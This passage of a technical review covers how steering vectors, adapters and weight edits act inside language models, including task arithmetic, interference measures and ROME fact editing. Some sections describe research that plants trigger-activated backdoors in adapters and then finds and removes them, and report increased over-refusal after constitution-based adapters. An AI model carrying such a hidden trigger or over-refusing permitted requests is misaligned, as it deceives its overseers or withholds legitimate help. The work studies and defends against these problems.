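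So dissimilar vectors can have similar effects because they act through the same parts of the network. But the three methods were not fully independent, because all the vectors entered at the same layer and some training responses for the two learned vectors came from a model steered with the mean difference.

### Where an attention head looks and what it copies

An attention head uses queries and keys to determine which tokens to attend to, then copies a transformed version of those tokens' activations, called values, to the current position. Researchers call these two steps the QK and OV circuits. A steering vector could change either one.

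Almost none of the highest-scoring edges led to queries or keys. Of the top 100 edges for Gemma's mean-difference vector, 16 led to values, 50 to feed-forward blocks and 34 directly to the output.

The algebra suggests why. Before a head receives h, the model divides h by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. If γ is the list of these weights and ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate, steering with s adds a multiple of s ⊙ γ to the head's input at every token. The head then applies a matrix W_OV and takes a weighted average over tokens. Since the steering contribution has the same direction at every token, the average is a multiple of

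(s ⊙ γ)W_OV

Cheng and colleagues call this the head's steering value vector. Suppose a head gives 70% of its attention to one token and 30% to another. It copies 0.7 of the steering contribution from the first and 0.3 from the second. If the normalisation is equal at both tokens, any other split would give the same total. The prompt can change the contribution's length but not its direction.

This predicts that changes in the heads' attention weights should matter little. To test the prediction, the researchers ran the model without steering before generating each token and saved its attention weights. They then generated the token from a steered run that used the saved weights. They did the same for values. In one further experiment, they subtracted the vector's direct contribution from the heads' values, and in another, from the input to the feed-forward blocks.

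| What the experimenters removed | Average loss of steering effect | Range over three models and two kinds of request |
|---|---|---|
| All changes in where heads look | 8.83 | 3–15 |
| All changes in what heads copy | 64.00 | 47–96 |
| Steering value vectors only | 47.00 | 17–86 |
| The vector's direct input to feed-forward blocks | 45.17 | 23–76 |

The paper gives these losses as percentages, but they are percentage-point differences in the share of requests that the model refused or answered. Full steering changed that share by 79 to 99 points, so freezing the attention weights removed about a tenth of the effect. For example, steered Llama refused 97% of harmless requests, compared with 86% when the attention weights were frozen and 1% when the values were frozen. The rows overlap because feed-forward blocks also respond to what heads have copied, so we can't treat the losses as shares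 of one total.

Feed-forward blocks receive about half of the top edges in all three models, but Cheng and colleagues did little to investigate what these blocks do. Their study also covered only refusal, at one layer per model. Other vectors can depend heavily on which tokens the attention heads attend to. For example, Wang and colleagues' backdoor vector, whose task required detecting a trigger in the prompt, stopped working without its changes to the queries.

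Sinii and colleagues studied a vector that improves mathematical reasoning and found a pattern closer to the refusal results. They added the vector just before the last block of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, then tried adding it at different points inside that block. Adding it after attention preserved over half of the improvement. Adding it to one particular head's values closed the remaining gap, while adding it to any single head's queries or keys did little. If a head copies the same vector regardless of where it attends, a constant added after attention should be able to replace it, and a vector they trained at that point did work as well as the original. In Llama, no single head closed the gap, but a vector trained after attention again worked equally well. The claim that the effect doesn't depend on where heads attend is therefore better supported than any claim about a particular head.

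### Reading and thinning a vector

When Cheng and colleagues multiplied one of the learned refusal vectors in Gemma by the model's output matrix, the top tokens included "disambiguazione", "httphttps" and the Finnish word for "sources". The vector is much easier to interpret after it passes through certain attention heads. Head 1 in layer 16 turns it into something close to "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety", and head 0 in layer 23 promotes "wouldn", "don" and "isn", the beginnings of negative contractions.

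Cheng and colleagues picked these words from the top 20, and the full lists also contain tokens such as "DockStyle" and "ciudad". Head 1 in layer 16 gave words for forbidding with all three vectors. The vectors may share a component, or this head may tend to produce such words for many inputs. Passing random vectors through it would help to distinguish the two. Head 6 in layer 17 seems to work against the steering. Its score was strongly negative, and its vector made sense only with the sign reversed, when it gave words about harm.

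The gradients also show which coordinates of the steering vector matter. Cheng and colleagues set coordinates with low average gradients to zero. Most of the effect remained after they removed 85% of the coordinates in Gemma (leaving about 350 of 2,304), 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama. Removing the smallest coordinates instead worked up to about 80%, so the gradients help mainly beyond that point. The coordinates kept by the gradient criterion for the three methods overlapped more than expected by chance.

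Removing most of the vector's coordinates increased its side effects, measured here by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well. On a general collection of text, Gemma's perplexity was 12.8 without steering, 17.6 with the full vector and 20.1 with 84% of the coordinates removed.

Which coordinates are sufficient also depends on the direction of steering. With only nine of its coordinates kept, Llama's mean-difference vector made the model refuse just 4.5% of harmless requests, but it retained most of its opposite effect of reducing refusals of harmful requests.

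### Decomposition with sparse autoencoders

Mayne and colleagues identified two problems in 2024 with using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to write a steering vector as a sum of labelled features instead of tracing it through the network. Steering vectors are unlike the activations on which an SAE is trained, and an SAE can't assign negative amounts to features.

An SAE's inability to assign negative activations can also produce false positives. In the corrigibility example, feature 14004 was active mainly on prompts without corrigibility, so the vector should reduce it. The SAE gave it an activation of zero and instead activated feature 3517, which was rarely active on either set of prompts. The two features' directions have a cosine similarity of −0.82, so a step of −1 along the first is also a step of +0.82 along the second. A reader of the feature list would conclude that the vector adds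 a concept that was hardly present in the data.

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* avoids both problems by training a new SAE on differences between activations. It pairs each activation from the positive texts with the most similar one from the negative texts and subtracts one from the other. Small differences are then normal inputs for the SAE, and it can have a separate feature for a decrease.

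One experiment used medical research questions as the positive texts and general instructions as the negative ones. In a late layer of Qwen2.5-7B, four features remained after filtering. A judge model described them as cell signalling and gene regulation, medical treatment, research studies, and diseases and their complications. The researchers steered answers to 128 everyday instructions with each feature and had a judge name the main concept the steering introduced. The names were more alike across answers steered with a single feature (an average similarity of 0.33) than across answers steered with the whole mean-difference vector (0.21). Part of this improvement came from the filtering, which also helped with randomly chosen differences. The result shows that the individual features have more uniform effects than the whole vector, but not that the four together reproduce the vector's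 effect.

Prasanth (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, applied a similar method to adapters in Gemma 2 9B. At every layer, when an SAE trained on the base model reconstructed the change the adapter made to h, the error was larger than the change. SAEs trained on these changes had errors of 34 to 65%. Prasanth concludes that tools built for the base model may miss what an adapter adds. This may be right, but for the reasons Mayne and colleagues gave, an ordinary SAE is likely to fail on differences between activations whether or not the adapter has introduced anything new.

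Prasanth also compared the two dictionaries. On average, the best match for a feature from the new SAEs had a cosine of only 0.071. The best of 16,384 matches between random directions in 3,584 dimensions would average about 0.067, so the new features are nearly as unrelated to the old ones as random directions would be. Prasanth instead compares 0.071 with about zero, the expected value for a single random pair. The adapters may have added new features, or many of the SAE's features may have barely moved from their random starting values. Prasanth acknowledges that the study lacks a comparison between two SAEs trained on the base model. The adapters also left the model's answers to test prompts unchanged, so there was no change in behaviour for the features to explain.

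Weight changes raise a further difficulty, because a matrix has both inputs and outputs. In *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*, Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on number theory and projected the weight change onto the directions of relevant SAE features. The projection removed about 97% of the change's size. Accuracy on number theory problems was 29.6% for the base model and 33.9% with the projected change, which was not a significant improvement. Adding the full change to 14 of the 34 layers raised accuracy to 39.4%.

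The paper's formula for the projection helps explain the loss. For each feature direction d, it computes d · ΔWd, which is how much the weight change adds along d when the input is also d. Suppose a weight change adds feature 2 when the input contains feature 1, and the two directions are perpendicular. Feature 1 as input produces no change along feature 1, and feature 2 as input produces no change at all, so the projection discards the whole weight change, even though two SAE features describe it perfectly. The 97% loss is therefore good evidence against this kind of projection, but weaker evidence that SAE features can't describe weight changes.

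Lei and colleagues still found SAEs useful for choosing the 14 layers. They picked layers where at least one feature was much more active on number theory than on other subjects. The result was sensitive to the threshold, since a slightly stricter one left 11 layers and no significant gain in number theory. This method can identify where to apply a weight change, but it doesn't explain what the change does there.

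### When a list of parts explains the intervention

A list of the parts an intervention's effect passes through locates the intervention but doesn't explain what happens in those parts. For example, Gröger and colleagues found that LoRA adapters kept 83% of their improvement when active only while the model processed the question, and 12% when active only while it generated the answer. This narrows the search considerably but doesn't show what the adapters change while the model processes the question.

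Some scores do not show whether a component helps. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) scores a component by how much ablating it changes the probability of the adapted model's preferred token, ignoring the sign. If that probability is 0.6, a component whose removal lowers it to 0.4 gets the same score as one whose removal raises it to 0.8.

The components of an ordinary adapter also depend on how one factorises the weight change. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) removes most of this ambiguity by changing the adapter. At each token, the modified adapter keeps only the k largest positive values of Ax and sets the rest to zero before multiplying by B. Each component then works as a conditional steering vector, where a row of A determines when it is active and a column of B is the vector it adds.

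Researchers trained models to repeat a hostile phrase whenever a prompt contained a trigger, then searched for a set of components that implements this backdoor. Ablating the set had to stop the backdoor on every test prompt, and keeping only the set had to preserve it, within sampling error. A set that covers most of an adapter can pass both tests without identifying anything specific, so its size matters. With adapters in nine layers of Gemma 2 2B, the median set contained 7.4% of the components in a sparse adapter and 69.4% in an ordinary LoRA adapter. Removing the same number of randomly chosen components left the backdoor intact in the sparse adapter but broke it in the ordinary one.

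Masiak and colleagues also planted backdoors in known places by letting poisoned training examples change only certain components. Ablating the planted components removed the backdoor every time, but keeping only those components preserved it in just 2 of 11 models. In all 11, a smaller set of the planted components did preserve it, so some planted components apparently suppress the behaviour when the rest of the adapter is off. Several different sets can also be sufficient on their own, so a set that passes both tests isn't necessarily the only one that can produce the backdoor. Finding one such set is enough to remove the backdoor with little damage to the model's other abilities, at least in adapters that span several layers. But Masiak and colleagues did not interpret the individual components, so the set doesn't explain how the trigger leads to the phrase.

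*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) examines rank-1 adapters, whose directions are fixed apart from scale and sign, and finds them about as interpretable as feed-forward neurons. For instance, some combinations of these adapters are active on mathematical operators. That label describes the model's state by identifying the text on which the adapters are active, but it doesn't explain how their output changes what the model does next.

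Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, come closer to an explanation. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version fine-tuned to reason at length. Crosscoders learn one dictionary for the activations of both models, but Hu and colleagues trained a sparse network at each layer to reproduce only the change in what the feed-forward block computes:

new block(x) ≈ old block(x) + T(x)

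Adding T to the old blocks, with the fine-tuned model's attention in place, typically recovered 50 to 90% of the accuracy gain. A judge model classified only about 8% of T's features as related to reasoning.

Hu and colleagues then asked why the fine-tuned model so often writes "Wait". In one case, the model had correctly found that the answer was 70 and still wrote "Wait" next. They traced the influences on that word to two groups of features. One promotes hesitation words, and the other is active at fixed positions in the chat formatting, such as the marker that opens the model's reply. They found no meaningful influence from the proposed answer and no features that checked it or expressed doubt. The explanation is therefore that fine-tuning taught the model to hesitate in this format, largely without a new mechanism for noticing mistakes.

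This account predicts what should happen when someone removes or adds the features. The two groups contain 5,623 features, or 2.4% of the total.

| Features | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| All | 5.5 |
| All except the hesitation group | 1.5 |
| All except both groups | 0.5 |
| Formatting group only | 0.2 |
| Hesitation group only | 1.5 |
| Both groups only | 8.2 |

Removing the hesitation group was bound to reduce hesitation, because the researchers had selected its features for promoting words like "wait". Stronger evidence comes from removing both groups together, which had far more effect than the sum of their separate effects, as the traced connections suggested. It also cut the length of responses by more than half without lowering accuracy on three of four benchmarks. On the fourth, a set of competition problems, accuracy fell from 26% to 20%, so some of the hesitation may have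 been useful.

The account is still incomplete. The two groups alone produce more hesitation than the full set, so other features must suppress it or replace it with different phrases. Hu and colleagues also decomposed only the feed-forward blocks. A model with the fine-tuned attention and the original feed-forward blocks showed little sign of long reasoning, so the attention changes are not enough by themselves, but they may still contribute when combined with the fine-tuned blocks.

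## Combination experiments: adding and subtracting weight changes

If we understand two weight changes separately, we should be able to predict what a model with both will do. Suppose one fine-tune makes a model better at reading handwritten digits and another makes it better at recognising cars. If neither affects anything else, a model with both weight changes should match the first model on digits and the second on cars. If it doesn't, at least one weight change does something its explanation left out, or the two affect each other.

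### Task arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, showed that simple arithmetic on weight changes often works. They set a model's weights to θ₀ + λτ, where θ₀ stands for the original weights, τ for a weight change and λ for a strength they chose on held-out data. For τ they used one of three combinations:

| Operation | Weight change | Intended result |
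|---|---|---|
| Addition | τ_A + τ_B | A model that can do both tasks |
| Negation | −τ_A | A model that loses a skill or habit |
| Analogy | τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A) | A model that can do task D, where A is to B as C is to D |

In "Editing Models with Task Arithmetic," Ilharco et al. tested addition on CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. They fine-tuned it separately on eight image-classification tasks, then added pairs of the resulting weight changes to the original model. The combined models kept, on average, 98.9% of the separate models' accuracy. To test negation, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting weight change from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random weight change of the same size altered neither number, so the drop in toxicity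 depended on the direction of the change as well as its size.

Negation might not have worked if fine-tuning had made GPT-2 toxic only by switching on units that are silent in the original model, since reversing the weight change would have left those units silent. The drop in toxicity suggests that the fine-tune acted partly on something the original model already used. The addition result is a less strict test than the 98.9% figure suggests, because tuning λ can hide some interference and two models can be equally accurate while classifying different images correctly.

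### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, defined the condition under which addition works perfectly. Weight disentanglement means that each weight change affects the model only on inputs from its own task. For two weight changes with strengths α₁ and α₂, the output f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) must equal

- f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁) if x belongs to task 1
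- f(x; θ₀ + α₂τ₂) if x belongs to task 2
- f(x; θ₀) if x belongs to neither.

The disentanglement error measures departures from this ideal. It is the share of predictions that differ between the combined model and each single-task model on that task's inputs, summed over the tasks. If the combined model labels 4% of the digit images and 3% of the car images differently, the error is 0.07. In CLIP, the error was small at low strengths but grew when both strengths exceeded 1.

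Weight changes can be disentangled even when their effects are not proportional to their strength. Earlier researchers had suspected that task arithmetic works because fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the output responds linearly. To test this, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues replaced CLIP with its linear approximation around θ₀ and added the same eight weight changes. In the smallest of three versions, the linear approximation had an average accuracy of 57.1%, compared with 71.4% for the real network, so the nonlinear part of the response contributes to accuracy. The linear approximation kept more of its own single-task accuracy (82% compared with 77%), so it was better disentangled despite being less accurate.

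### An explanation based on separate features

Weight disentanglement describes a result without explaining how it comes about. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, propose that it arises when a model uses different internal features for different tasks. By a feature they mean the activation that goes with one column of a weight matrix. In a linear approximation, the car fine-tune changes the output on a digit image x by

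τ_car · ∇f(x)

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. They assume that no feature matters for both tasks. The gradient on a digit image is then zero for every column that the car task uses, and the car fine-tune leaves every other column unchanged, so each term in the product contains a zero. With four columns, each reduced to one number, the gradient might be (5, 2, 0, 0) and the weight change (0, 0, 1, 3), which gives zero. If the car task also used the second column, the weight change might be (0, 1, 1, 3), and the output on digit images would change by 2.

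As evidence, Liu and colleagues show that the angles between columns of CLIP's weight matrices cluster tightly around 90°. Their theory predicts this for columns that serve different tasks, but random vectors with hundreds of coordinates are also nearly perpendicular, so the observation supports the theory only weakly. They acknowledge that their assumption rarely holds in practice. The proof also depends on the linear approximation, which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found inadequate for CLIP.

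Liu and colleagues then added a penalty during fine-tuning that pushes the columns of each weight change to be perpendicular. In the smallest CLIP model, this raised the accuracy of the eight-task sum from 70.3% to 73.4%. As a share of the single-task models' accuracy, it rose much more, from 77.6% to 93.9%. These figures imply that the accuracy of the single-task models themselves fell from about 91% to about 78%. The penalty helps, but most of the apparent reduction in interference seems to come from less accurate single-task models, which have less accuracy to lose.

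In language models, the geometry of weight changes has poorly predicted whether they combine well. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, merged groups of eight fine-tunes using up to five methods. The choice of tasks mattered far more than the choice of method. Losses from merging correlated strongly with differences between the models' hidden states and hardly at all with measures of conflict between their weights. *PermDoRA* (2026) reports that taking adapters' geometry into account when merging them did not substantially reduce interference.

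### Measuring interference

Weight disentanglement applies only when two tasks have separate inputs. Digits and cars do, but a fine-tune for politeness and another for answering in French would both act on every prompt. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, developed a measure that works when both weight changes affect the same input. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on tasks such as code, mathematics and safety, rescaled the weight changes to the same length, and combined them in pairs:

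θ(α, β) = θ₀ + αΔ_a + βΔ_b

Both strengths run from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.2, which gives a 7 × 7 grid. Along two edges of the grid, only one weight change is present. For the 36 points where both are present, Zhu and colleagues predict the next-token logits from those edges:

ℓ_add(α, β) = ℓ(α, 0) + ℓ(0, β) − ℓ(0, 0)

They subtract ℓ(0, 0) because both single-change runs already include the original model's logits.

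Two tiny networks show what this prediction isolates. In the series network, the weight changes act one after the other, and the output is (1 + α)²(1 + β). In the parallel network, they act on separate paths, and the output is (1 + α)² + β.

| Weight changes, at full strength | Series network | Parallel network |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | 4 | 4 |
| B alone | 2 | 2 |
| Additive prediction (4 + 2 − 1) | 5 | 5 |
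| Both | 8 | 5 |
| Interaction | 3 | 0 |

Applying A and B together reveals a difference between these networks that testing each separately, at any strength, would not. A and B alter different weights in both networks, so they are perpendicular, and the combination also shows why perpendicular weight changes can interfere.

The effect of A is nonlinear. At half strength it adds 1.25 to the output, and at full strength it adds 3. If we had predicted the full-strength output by doubling the half-strength effects of A and B, we would have got 1 + 2.5 + 1 = 4.5. The actual output of the parallel network is 0.5 higher, and we would have mistaken that difference for an interaction. The additive prediction avoids this error because it uses the effect of A measured at each strength.

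For a real model, Zhu and colleagues convert the predicted logits into probabilities and measure their Jensen–Shannon divergence from the combined model's actual probabilities. This divergence is zero when two distributions are identical. They average it over prompts and grid points, then divide by the average divergence between the combined model and the original to get the interaction ratio. A ratio of 5% means that the prediction error is 5% as large as the total change. The table shows the ratio for two pairs of fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

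| Prompts | Code + mathematics | Code + safety |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Code | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| General instructions | 1.7% | 9.3% |
| Safety | 4.2% | 6.2% |

The code and safety weight changes interact much more than the code and mathematics changes do on code prompts, but not on mathematics prompts. The difference on code and instruction prompts also appeared in smaller and larger Qwen models, in Llama-3.1-8B, and after fine-tuning all the weights of the smallest Qwen model, so it isn't specific to one adapter setup.

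Two fine-tunes can have a high ratio without conflicting. When Zhu and colleagues combined a code fine-tune with a random direction of the same length, the ratio was at most 0.5%. When they combined two training runs on the same task, it was 9.3% on code prompts, higher than the ratio for code and safety. They had expected a value near zero. One likely reason is redundancy, since a second copy of a weight change can add little once the first has produced most of the effect.

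### Predicting which pairs will interact

Before training fine-tunes for summarisation and translation, Zhu and colleagues predicted that each would interact more with safety or instruction-following than with mathematics. They therefore expected a high ratio for four pairs and a low ratio for two. All eight comparisons between a high pair and a low pair came out as predicted. Averaged over six kinds of prompt, the ratios were 9.4 to 16.6% for the high pairs, and 6.1 and 8.5% for the low pairs.

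This is weaker evidence than eight independent successes would be, because the pairs share fine-tuned models. Shuffling the task labels behind the predictions while keeping the trained models fixed gives only twelve possible assignments. Only the actual assignment got all eight predictions right, so the exact p-value is 1/12, or 0.083, the lowest this design could produce. The predictions held in every case on instruction, safety and summarisation prompts, but in only half of the cases on code prompts and 37.5% on mathematics prompts.

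The format of a prompt also changes the result. On 60 public code prompts, the ratio for code and safety exceeded that for code and mathematics by 6.9 percentage points. When the experimenters put the same prompts into the instruction template they had used for fine-tuning, the gap shrank to 0.3 points. In a chat format that had not been used in fine-tuning, the gap grew to 12.5 points, although the experimenters had predicted it would shrink there too.

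Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, traced the shrinking gap to the denominator of the ratio. In the familiar template, the fine-tunes change the output about 13 times as much, but the interaction doesn't get smaller. If the interaction is 0.002 and the total change rises from 0.025 to 0.32, the ratio falls from 8% to 0.6%. The low ratio in this template correctly measures relative error, but it doesn't mean the interaction has gone away.

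The interactions may also matter little for the finished text. Zhu and colleagues applied the same four-term subtraction to the share of programming problems that each model solved. The result was 4.1 percentage points on one benchmark, with a 95% interval from −2.4 to 12.6, and about zero on another. Their main measure covers only the first token of an answer, so it doesn't show whether the code works.

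### Additivity and mechanism

When the additive prediction holds, we can explain two weight changes separately and add up their effects. This applies only to the inputs, strengths and outputs that the experimenter tested. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) extends the result to a network's internal activity. In the last blocks of fine-tuned models, the features of a model with two weight changes were close to a sum of the features from two models with one change each. Zhu found this approximation uniformly good in language models, so it can't explain why some pairs interact more than others.

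Additivity does not show that two weight changes act through different components, because a single component that responds linearly can carry both effects, and they will add exactly. Whether two effects are additive can also depend on how we measure the output. In the series network, the effects add if we measure the logarithm of the output, since log 8 = log 4 + log 2, even though the weight changes act one after the other on the same path.

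A combined model can also give a wrong answer when the effects of its fine-tunes add up exactly. For example, if one fine-tune raises the logit of the right answer by 3 and another raises the logit of a wrong answer by 5, the combined model may give the wrong answer. This would count towards the disentanglement error but not towards the interaction ratio, so the two measures can lead to different conclusions about whether fine-tunes interfere.

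Zhu's experiments suggest that failures of this kind are real. At a chosen layer, Zhu computed the interaction in the residual stream,

I = h(both) − h(A) − h(B) + h(neither)

and subtracted it from the combined model's activation. After removal in an early layer, the later layers rebuilt it to about 99% of its original size. Zhu then tried this on combined models whose performance had collapsed. Removing the interaction recovered none of the lost performance in a small model and at most 4% in a 7-billion-parameter one, even when Zhu removed it at every token position. In these models, the damage apparently came from what the weight changes did individually.

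In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) had frontier models edit the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B directly, without training, so that it would perform tasks such as giving antonyms or translating into French. Many of the edits used a few feed-forward units that activate on the prompt format and add a vector for the task. Edits by one of the frontier models averaged 88.5% accuracy in the original format but only 13% when the prompt was changed to a question and answer. If we combined an antonym edit and a French edit of this kind, both would activate on every prompt in the shared format. If the edits used separate units in the same layer, their contributions would add exactly at that layer, but the two task vectors would conflict. We can predict this conflict because we know what activates the units, which we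 could not have learned by measuring additivity.

### Comparing fine-tunes across models

Two weight changes can be added only if they belong to the same model. Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, get around this by describing a fine-tune through its effect on the match between images and texts. For a fixed set of images and class names, they compute

D_ij = (similarity of image i and text j after fine-tuning) − (similarity before)

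where similarity is the cosine between the model's representations of the image and the text. If fine-tuning raises the similarity between a satellite photograph and the word "forest" from 0.22 to 0.31, that entry is 0.09. The table of entries, or descriptor, has the same shape for every model.

Park and Cho fine-tuned six models on eight tasks. Descriptors of the same task from different models had an average cosine similarity of 0.473, compared with 0.227 for different tasks in the same model. On average, the descriptor therefore reflects the task more than the model, but two satellite-image tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.573, higher than the same-task average.

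With an agreement of 0.473, the descriptors also differ considerably. If each descriptor consisted of a shared part and an unrelated, model-specific part of equal length, the expected cosine would be 0.5, so the model-specific part is about as large as the shared one.

To test whether the shared part is useful, Park and Cho edited the last layer of one model to reproduce descriptors from others. Combining descriptors for two tasks, taken from two other models, raised accuracy by 18.1 and 11.6 percentage points. These were 80% and 74% of the gains from the edited model's own descriptors. Random descriptors of the same size made performance much worse.

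Park and Cho suggest that every model's weight change is a "shadow" of one model-independent object. A more modest explanation is that all the models learned the same labels, so each had to move forest images towards the word "forest", though possibly in different ways. The transfer results fit both explanations, because a descriptor records only the effect of a fine-tune. In matched tests, Park and Cho also fitted a low-rank adapter to the same descriptors. It performed at least as well as the last-layer edit on the transferred tasks, and it lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a general image benchmark, by 0.2 points, compared with 3.4 for the edit. Two interventions fitted to the same descriptors can therefore have quite different side effects.

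### Subtracting a control fine-tune

Fine-tuning on any set of documents teaches a model about their style and format as well as their content. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, use subtraction to isolate the content. They generated about 18,000 stories and advice conversations from Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants its Claude models to have. They generated a similar number from a handbook on careful work that contains nothing about ethics. After training one adapter on each collection from the same starting point, they subtracted one from the other:

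ΔW = B_C A_C − B_K A_K

Here C is the constitution and K is the control. The difference between two rank-4 adapters is an adapter of rank at most 8, so they could store and scale it like any other. They also trained steering vectors whose strength depends on the input, and subtracted the vectors' outputs in the same way.

In Qwen3.5-4B, the constitution-trained interventions raised the rate of successful defence against multi-turn jailbreaks by about 15 percentage points. Subtracting the control increased this gain to about 30 points. However, the model also refused harmless requests 10 to 18 points more often and did somewhat worse at coding and using tools.

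On its own, the control made the model easier to jailbreak and less likely to refuse harmless requests, so subtracting it pushes the model towards refusal. Suppose the constitution adapter raises the defence rate by 15 points and the control lowers it by 15, so that subtracting the control from the adapter gives a gain of 30. If the control's loss comes from training on synthetic documents of any kind, the constitution adapter includes the same loss, and its content accounts for all 30 points. Subtraction then isolates the content as intended. But the loss may instead come from the control's subject matter, which is mostly helping people with everyday tasks. In that case the constitution's content accounts for only 15 points, and the other 15 come from reversing the effect of the control's subject matter.

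Both explanations predict the same result for the difference adapter. Lowet and Kurzeja found that the constitution and control steering directions partly align, which supports the idea of a shared component but doesn't show that this component weakens the defence. Repeating the subtraction with several controls on unrelated subjects would help distinguish the explanations, because a loss caused by synthetic documents in general should appear with every control.

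## Benchmarks of fact editing: what must change and what must not

A fact edit changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to one question, such as which city the Space Needle is in. Because the goal is narrow, researchers can list in advance which other answers should change and which should stay the same, though making this list has proved harder than expected. They can then count the edit's side effects by comparing the model's answers with the list.

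### How ROME edits a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the best-known method, ROME (rank-one model editing). They first looked for the place in the network where a fact matters, using a form of activation patching called causal tracing. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give an example. A model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", lowers this to 0.001. The experimenter then restores the original activations at one token, in a few neighbouring layers, and computes

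tracing effect = (p(restored) − p(noised)) / (p(clean) − p(noised))

If restoring them raises the probability to 0.462, the tracing effect is 0.5. On average, the early site with large effects was at the subject's last token, in the feed-forward blocks of the early to middle layers.

The second stage rewrites one of those blocks. ROME treats the block's output matrix W as a lookup table that turns a key k into a value v, so that Wk = v. The key is the activation that enters W at the last token of the subject. Gradient descent finds a new value v* that would make the model give the new answer if the block produced it there. ROME then adds a matrix ΔW chosen so that

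(W + ΔW)k ≈ v*

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) points out that ΔW has rank one, so it has the same form as a rank-1 LoRA adapter. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same method to Mamba, a non-transformer architecture.

The simplest matrix that does the job is

ΔW = (v* − v)kᵀ / (k·k)

For any other key k′, the edit adds v* − v multiplied by (k·k′)/(k·k). If k = (1, 2), a subject with the key (2, 1) gets 80% of the change, and one with the key (2, −1) gets none. ROME also uses statistics on how keys vary across many subjects. This alters how it measures overlap, but each key's share of the change still depends on its overlap with k.

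These models process text from left to right, so the key, which is the activation at the last token of "The Space Needle", can't depend on what comes after it. The edit therefore adds the same vector whether the rest of the prompt is about the city or the architect.

### One edit and its consequences

*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) defines the three measures researchers originally used to judge edits. Reliability means the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Generality means it also gives that answer to prompts with the same meaning. Locality means its answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

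These measures leave out everything that follows from the new fact. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test these consequences. In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows this edit under each of the benchmark's six tests, and adds a paraphrase and an unrelated fact from the older kind of evaluation.

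| Test | Question | Desired answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Who is a brother or sister of Prince? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Alias | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Logical generalisation | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
| Two-step inference, type I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Two-step inference, type II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe |
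| Preservation | Who else is a sibling of Prince? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | As before |
| Unrelated fact | What is the capital of France? | As before |

In type I, the second step starts from the new answer, Carminowe. In type II, the model has to identify Prince as the founder of Paisley Park Records before it can use the edited fact.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

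Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different layers and tokens. It worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, roughly where tracing effects were largest, and they took this to confirm that the feed-forward blocks there store the facts. But their comparison used averages over many facts, so it couldn't show whether tracing an individual fact reveals where to edit it.

Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, already knew. They edited each fact at several layers and calculated a rewrite score, which is the increase in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible increase. For example, a rise from 0.02 to 0.90 gives a score of 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90. At layer 6, which ROME uses by default, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other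 layers there was almost no relation. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

They then replaced inserting a false fact with four tasks more like tracing: erasing the true fact, strengthening it, restoring the answer the model gives to the noised prompt, and training the model to give the right answer despite the noise. Across four editing methods, the tracing effect explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variance. Even for training on noised prompts, the task most like tracing, the additional variance explained was only about 3%.

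Causal tracing suggests that GPT-J carries many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet editing layers 4 to 9 changes them without difficulty. Hase and colleagues prefer the interpretation that tracing shows where a model carries a fact, but that someone may be able to change the fact in other layers. One could also conclude that causal tracing is misleading.

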